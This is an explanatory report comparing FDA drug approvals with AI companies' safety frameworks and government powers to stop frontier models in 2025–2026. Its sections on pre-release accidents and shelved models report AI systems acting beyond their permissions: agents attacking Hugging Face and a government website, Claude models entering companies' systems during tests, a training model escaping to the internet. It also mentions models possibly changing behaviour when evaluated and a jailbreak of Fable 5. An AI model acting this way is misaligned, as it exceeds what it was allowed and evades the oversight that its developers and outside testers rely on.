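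More recent figures look better, partly because they leave out drugs that the FDA refused and has not since approved. In 2023, the FDA's drug centre approved 55 novel drugs, 46 of them (84%) on the first attempt. The equivalent figure in the older study is 151 out of 222, or 68%. First-time success has probably become more common, but one year's results are not enough to show by how much.

The FDA refused drugs for a similar mix of reasons in 2025. Citeline's *Complete Response Letters* reports that the agency wanted a new trial of PTC Therapeutics' vatiquinone and more confirmatory evidence for Outlook Therapeutics' Lytenava, while Telix's Zircaix, a radioactive drug, had quality problems.

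### What changed in 2025 and 2026

For most of its history the FDA kept refusal letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. In July 2025 it put more than 200 letters into a public database, but all of them concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). That September it made a larger change, releasing 89 letters for products that it had rejected since 2024 and that their sponsors had dropped, and promising to publish new letters promptly. RAPS quoted a lawyer who thought this might violate the FDA's own disclosure rules.

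The FDA publishes its letters in the *Complete Response Letters* database after removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Its reasons for publishing them include helping other developers avoid known mistakes and ensuring that companies give investors full information. Outsiders can now check a company's account of a refusal against the FDA's, as Debevoise warns its clients in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026).

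Publication still depends on whether the agency chooses to continue. In July 2026 the health department confirmed that the FDA had paused the release of letters for unapproved drugs. A few days later the agency released 16 more, according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026).

In June 2025 the FDA also tried to speed up some reviews by announcing national priority vouchers for companies whose products serve aims such as meeting a public health need or making drugs in the United States. It aimed to decide on these products within one or two months, partly by gathering the reviewers for a single joint meeting instead of passing the application between them. A voucher doesn't change the legal standard for approval, but reviewers have much less time to rerun analyses and inspect sites unless the company submits parts of its application early.

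The biggest dispute was over how many large trials a sponsor needs. The FDA traditionally read the law as requiring two adequate and well-controlled studies. In 1997 Congress expressly allowed it to rely on one study plus confirmatory evidence, and reviewers often did so. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial (a trial designed to support approval).

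In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the norm. Makary was the FDA commissioner and Prasad ran the agency's biologics centre. They argued that a second trial mainly protects against a chance result, and that researchers now have other ways to tell whether a drug works, such as evidence that it hits its biological target. They added that two badly designed trials can both give misleading results, and estimated that one pivotal study costs $30 million to $150 million.

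A second trial makes a false positive much less likely. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will wrongly show a benefit about 250 times in 10,000. Two independent trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000, because 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625.

The practical effect depends on how many drugs in late trials work. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 do, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial, 270 working drugs and about 17 useless ones pass, so roughly 6% of the successes are useless drugs. The overall pass rate is about 29%, in line with the FDA's estimate that 25–30% of drugs move on from phase 3. If each drug has to succeed in two trials, useless drugs fall to about 0.2% of the successes, but only 243 working drugs pass instead of 270.

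Confirmatory evidence has to close the gap between 6% and 0.2%. Prasad and Makary's case is strong for a drug such as imatinib, a leukaemia treatment with a well-understood mechanism and an effect so large that it shows up in national death rates. Their case is weaker for drugs with a vague mechanism and a small benefit, and they accepted that the FDA might still require two trials for such drugs. Drugs for common diseases are the most affected, since treatments for cancer and rare diseases already tended to win approval on one trial, as AJMC noted.

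Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had made the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Both authors, Makary and Prasad, had left the agency by the end of May. In July Diamantas said that two of their other articles were not statements of FDA policy (BioSpace, *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*). He referred readers to the FDA's guidance database, which lists its official policies.

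The FDA's revised draft guidance, issued in June 2026, is milder than the article. It treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine way to prove effectiveness but does not make it the explicit default. Lawyers disagree about its effect. According to the Mondaq article that quotes the statute, the draft mostly formalizes what reviewers already did and does not clearly reduce the evidence they expect. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

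The comment period closed in September, and the document remains a non-binding draft, so as of December 2026 the law is the same as it has been since 1997. The FDA decides case by case whether one good trial with confirmatory evidence is enough. The agency is also working on a separate approach to rare diseases, which have few patients available for trials. It is taking comments on that framework until 11 December, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

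### One drug from refusal to approval

Elamipretide is a treatment for Barth syndrome, a rare and often fatal genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles. Its developer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, tested it against a placebo in only 12 patients, each of whom took both in turn. The drug did not beat the placebo on either of the trial's two main measures, walking distance and fatigue. Patients who kept taking it afterwards seemed to improve, but they knew they were on the drug, and the company had to compare them with records of untreated patients.

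In 2021 the FDA refused to file Stealth's application for elamipretide. Stealth applied again in 2024, and that October an advisory committee voted 10 to 6 that the drug was effective. The FDA missed its decision deadline in April 2025, and the drug stayed off the market. In May the agency sent a complete response letter, declining to approve the application as submitted.

Reviewers still found the evidence inadequate, but the letter outlined a way for Stealth to seek accelerated approval, Citeline reported. Accelerated approval lets the FDA rely on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit in a serious disease. The company resubmitted the application on that basis, using an increase in patients' knee muscle strength as the early sign.

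The FDA approved elamipretide for patients weighing at least 30 kilograms on 19 September 2025, less than four months after refusing it. Stealth had asked for approval on a more limited claim, without running a new trial. It still has to confirm that the gain in muscle strength helps patients in their daily lives.

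## How do AI companies decide whether to proceed?

AI companies use rules they wrote themselves, called frontier safety frameworks, to decide whether to proceed with a model. A framework lists the capabilities that could make a model dangerous and links them to safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first one in 2023. OpenAI followed, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Some of OpenAI's current rules therefore appear only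 in its blog posts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | The calendar (a report every three to six months), or a significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, or an unexpected jump in an existing model's abilities | Signs that a model is nearing a listed capability level |
| Who tests | Its own experts, and outsiders "as appropriate" | Its own staff, sometimes with outsiders | Its own staff, and outsiders where Google thinks fit |
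| Who recommends | The experts who draft the report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Internal reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
| What happens at a threshold | The company applies the safeguards it has planned for that threshold | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A mitigation plan, and a written safety argument before release |
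| Who may change the rules | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google |

In all three companies, the people who test the model and the people who decide on it have the same employer.

### What counts as dangerous

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

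Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. In September 2025, it added one for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

Anthropic has four thresholds:

1. A model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
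2. A model could stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of that kind, with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse.
3. People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that sabotage by the systems could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
4. A model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, including the teams that build AI.

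The list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although these have caused Anthropic some of its most public trouble this year.

The fourth threshold depends heavily on the company's own judgement. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic must also compare the pace with the fastest progress it has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, but that share does not show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

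Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. The new one has no equivalent of the lower research threshold, but it keeps the main duty that the threshold would have triggered, which was to explain publicly how the company limits the risk that its models pursue goals of their own.

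Anthropic may since have reached one of the remaining thresholds. Techkoll's Swedish article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company had activated part of the policy by mid-November.

### From test to decision

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release may go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors.

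Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an idea of what the two decision-makers read. The company makes eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

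The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might hide things better, and notice tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Before its shares went on sale in November, the company also warned investors that Claude may change its behaviour when it infers that it is under evaluation, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). A good test result is weaker evidence if the model may behave differently outside the test. The FDA does not have this problem, since a drug cannot tell a trial from ordinary treatment.

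Anthropic also asks Claude to review the risk assessment. Claude may spot mistakes, but its review is hard to rely on because the assessment addresses whether Claude can deceive people.

OpenAI's staff usually run automated tests first, and experts look more closely if the results cause concern. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he names makes the final decision, which can include accepting whatever risk remains. A board committee oversees the process.

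AI companies can make these judgments quickly. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that tests of Astra over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By contrast, the FDA has weeks to consider even a first trial.

Google's framework is the least specific about who decides. Frontier Risk reviewed the current version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It welcomed a new set of capability levels and stronger security against theft, but found the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

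### Training and internal use

All three frameworks now cover more than release, but to different degrees.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. After this summer's accidents, OpenAI went further. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still writing a framework for it.

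By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had described safety reviews before each of three stages. In research, staff confine the model to sealed test environments. In internal deployment, employees may let it use the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and other systems. In external deployment, customers can use it.

OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room. Before a model produces output in a research task, the software running it requests permission from Control Room. If staff or an automatic monitor stops the task, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, the models wait until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this rule already covered frontier research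 and would soon cover the rest.

As with the sale of a drug, nothing happens without permission, but here OpenAI grants it.

Anthropic's reports cover an unreleased model only if the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models it has already reported on. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish an analysis. It reviews some models before using them internally, but the public may learn of the risks only after that use has begun. A later Risk Report must discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable.

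In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google extended the reviews it had required before public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both let rivals' actions affect the requirements they set for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure.

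The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The company with weaker safeguards could not cite the stronger one to justify weakening them further, but the stronger company could still lower its safeguards to just above the weaker one's.

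Anthropic limits when its strictest commitments apply. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated-research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

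The practical weakness is that companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. If it is unsure of its lead, the commitment does not take effect, which reverses the burden of proof a drug sponsor faces. The company can still choose to be careful.

If Anthropic considers the danger from the whole industry high, and defends going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must say so publicly and compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. This is the only case in which the policy takes the final decision away from the two executives.

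### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made a firmer promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still tied release to safeguards, and a model that crossed a threshold needed the stronger set. If the company could not apply them immediately, it had to bring the interim risk down to an acceptable level.

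On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the promise to pause even if other developers did not. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

It argues that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because the risk to society depends on all developers. On this view, if the careful company pauses and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence other developers.

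This is a serious argument, but it depends on facts that may differ from case to case. The other companies must be close behind and less careful, and the pausing company's influence must matter more than the time gained by a pause. A pause might also persuade others to stop, and this year's pauses at OpenAI did prompt discussion of slowing down across the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Because it gave up the pledge in advance, nobody will see whether it would have kept the pledge when doing so hurt the company.

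In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. The company sets these goals, decides whether it has met them and retires them. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that it had met, nearly three months early, a target for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. It had compared its automated testing system with the results of a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

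In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, though few people had doubted this.

The company has issued five versions of the policy in less than five months, counting February's. One revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Some changes strengthened outside checks, for instance by letting the trust request an external review. Still, outsiders can rely less on a rule that the company can rewrite every few weeks than on the FDA's regulation on holds, which has long stayed the same.

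### Do the frameworks bind the companies?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the February rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He expected the new policy to influence the company somewhat, but saw flexibility as its basic design principle.

In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized Anthropic for abandoning the commitment, among other things. He added that the separate framework it wrote to comply with new laws contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI has a similar legal document, but OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

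Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts Amodei's long reply to Calvin. Amodei listed costly decisions that Anthropic had made, including strict filters on biological questions, support for a California safety law and the delay of its Mythos model. He pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for any of them. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had cost the company a lot, but thought other considerations had forced several of them in ways not obvious to the public.

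In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accusing it of trading on a reputation for safety while retreating from its commitments. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatures show that many people share the complaint, and the policy change is public, but neither shows that Anthropic has released a model that its old policy would have stopped.

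Amodei argues that the company's conduct matters more than the wording. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risks depend on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold one back. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, granted that this was sometimes true. But he doubted that careful practice would be enough for much more powerful systems, or that a company can set a good example while racing to build them.

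OpenAI faced a related objection in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new structure and the attention to internal deployment, but objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure the company had to be that they worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's later call for safety cases partly answers this objection, because a safety case has to argue from evidence that the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI still decides whether the argument succeeds.

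### Accidents before release

Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing their models, before any release review applied.

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of them. One of OpenAI's models also hacked an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not tested that figure.

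Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems without permission, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, and it later disclosed a fourth. All four occurred during cybersecurity evaluations run by an outside partner. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that a misconfigured test explained the behaviour better than misaligned goals did, but it later retreated from that letter. Both explanations may be partly right, since somebody left a way out of the test and the models used it.

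On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was still training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The automatic monitor watching the training caught it.

In each case, the company tested a model with dangerous skills in an environment that the company wrongly believed was closed. The nearest equivalent in drug development is the first dose given to a person, which the FDA can prevent, but nobody outside these companies had to approve the tests in advance.

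### When companies stopped themselves

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and early access allowed the organisations to repair their systems. Anthropic made the decision itself, mainly on the evidence of its own tests, and published an account of the results. The organisations could check the claims about the model's abilities against their own software, but not whether safety was the only reason for the delay. A company that lacked the computing power to serve everyone might have made the same choice.

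The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy do not cover cyberattacks, so they did not require the restriction. Anthropic's most prominent act of restraint this year was therefore discretionary, which supports Amodei's point that a company may do more than its rules require. The rules also would not have prevented a general release.

OpenAI paused in August after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. The company drew on its own investigation and tests. Outside researchers also examined the attack, which had left traces on another company's systems, and published their findings. They had less opportunity to judge whether the new protections were good enough to justify resuming. According to Constantin, the monitoring alone increased the computing power needed by about 20%.

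The pause in September was shorter and broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the model in training reached the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the live internet. OpenAI found the problem, decided to pause, chose the remedy and later published a description of all three. It has since invited four outside organisations to study its models, but they began only in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

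OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back. This is probably the closest any AI company has come to an FDA refusal, because OpenAI withheld a finished product with a planned release date after it failed a test.

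Outsiders know much less about the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra than about a refused drug, for which the FDA now often publishes its reasons. OpenAI chose what to disclose about the model, and the public cannot repeat the tests because it never came out. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the earlier version. It may have fixed the fault by then, but outsiders cannot easily compare the two models to check.

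### Releasing a model rated Critical

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September was the first test of what OpenAI would do with a model at Critical, its highest danger level. The company's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed, and required the company to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard in August, when the model was already awaiting release.

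A precise standard would have been hard to write earlier, since nobody had built such a model. But the company was setting the standard when it already knew the candidate model and was losing money every week it delayed. The FDA can also be flexible about evidence, but it does not sell the drug.

When OpenAI announced the rating, it published its reasons, a summary of its tests and the limits on access. It began releasing the model to customers two days later, so outsiders had little time to examine any of this first.

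Some of the evidence became easier to check later. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a second Critical model, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high in severity. Mozilla has started to release fixes, so the finding does not rest on OpenAI's word alone.

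This confirms that such models can do what the rating implies. Confirming that the safeguards work is much harder, because a browser's maker can examine a flaw in it, but a safeguard that works leaves no incident to examine. Outsiders can therefore check OpenAI's reasons for caution more easily than its reasons for release.

### Missing decisions

Outsiders cannot work out how often AI companies decide not to proceed. The FDA study that counted first-time refusals of new drugs has no equivalent for AI models. Companies have good reason to announce a pause that makes them look responsible, but they may have dropped other models quietly.

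Decisions to proceed against advice are even harder to find. Under Anthropic's policy, internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the two executives before they decide, and afterwards to the board and the trust. At least 200 employees see the full report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. If a breach is confirmed and poses a material safety risk, the company must tell the board but "may" tell the public. None of these rules requires Anthropic to publish an objection that the executives overruled.

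The lapses Anthropic has published are mild. In October 2024 it admitted that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. These disclosures are useful, but a company reviewing its own compliance is more likely to publish a missed deadline than a serious disagreement about whether to proceed.

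Resignations reveal some of these disagreements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September over the industry's approach to safety and later joined a protest outside its offices, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. But a resignation seldom shows which decision the person opposed or what evidence their managers had. The California lawsuit could reveal more if it forces OpenAI to hand over internal documents about the 80 alleged incidents.

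## What power do governments have to stop an AI model?

AI companies made most of the decisions about their own models in 2026, but governments can sometimes stop a model. China does not let a company open a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted its security assessment. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model from the market. The United States does not require a licence for AI models, but in June a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

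The table sorts these powers, as they stood in December 2026, by the six parts of a gate.

| Part of the gate | US voluntary review | US export controls | EU AI Act | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer offers a model for review | The Commerce Department decides to act | A suspected breach, or a serious risk | Launch of a service to the public |
| Evidence | Classified tests of hacking ability | Whatever officials hold | Company documents and the Commission's own tests | Checks of training data, answers and refusals |
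| Producer and checker | The developer supplies the model, agencies test it | The government does both | The developer produces, the Commission checks | The company tests, officials check |
| Standard | Secret | National security | Breach of the Act, or "serious and substantiated concern" | A national standard with pass marks |
| Default rule | Model proceeds | Model proceeds | Model proceeds | Service waits |
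| Enforcement | None | Criminal and civil penalties | Fines | Orders to suspend the service |

### The order of 2 June

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public unsettled the Trump administration, which had tried to keep AI regulation to a minimum. In May, when Hassett made his comparison with the FDA, the press reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. An early draft of the executive order would have required it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

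A draft executive order that Trump was due to sign gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, he signed a revised order that lowered the limit to 30 days, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*.

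The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the review in two steps. First, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to attack computers. Second, a developer may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

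Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report, described officials' 30 days of access as coming before public release. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could give officials a week and still comply.

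The order sets out no next step if the review goes badly. Officials may tell the developer what they found, but section 3(c) rules out any requirement to get their permission. The review also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Because the order creates no rights enforceable in court, a developer could not rely on it to sue officials who kept a model for longer than 30 days.

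### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working procedure. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials arranged to discuss it with the industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Three people familiar with the discussions then said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

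By 10 September the standards were still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI did disclose that it had submitted Astra, and Altman called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release the framework. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

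There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass those tasks. These reasons don't justify hiding who takes part, how long reviews last or what officials do with a bad result. The FDA, for example, removes trade secrets from the refusal letters it publishes but keeps its rules public.

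The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none. The FDA combines the two roles too, writing guidance and then judging applications against it, but Congress wrote its basic standard, companies can read that standard, and courts can review how the agency applies it.

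### What government testers can do

Two government institutes test frontier models for safety. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

CAISI depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and renegotiated them this year, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's staff look for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make biological or chemical weapons.

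Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do, including what a user might get from it after defeating its protections. The testers can work in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. They can also assess models after release and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*).

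The AI Security Institute, part of the UK government's technology department, does similar work, testing models and their safeguards with the developers' cooperation. In December 2025 it reported that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Either institute can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but neither can stop the developer from releasing it. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could close it or change its task without asking Congress. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, and points out that such tests would also favour large, rich companies.

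A company that wants early warning of flaws still has reason to give good testers voluntary access, and a government that knows what a model can do is better prepared for its release. But a developer with something to hide can refuse, and the UK institute's access may also depend on the US government. In October, Conner asked whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

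### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government took its strongest action against a frontier model ten days after the June order, using different powers. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

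On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

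CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including American customers the directive did not name, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A company that sells a model to hundreds of millions of people does not usually know their nationalities. Many customers also reach the model through other companies' software, where a request may come from an automated program.

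The letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards, but they had provided only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

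The administration said publicly that it feared hostile actors could get past the guardrails. It has not published its evidence, so most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted the withdrawal reversed. If the company's description is accurate, the finding was weak grounds for withdrawing a model. Fable's safeguards could be better than any before them, as Anthropic claimed, and still fail against a determined attacker. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly.

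Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in use has similar weaknesses. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government first relaxed the restrictions in late June by letting Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic restored both models. The suspension had lasted 18 days.

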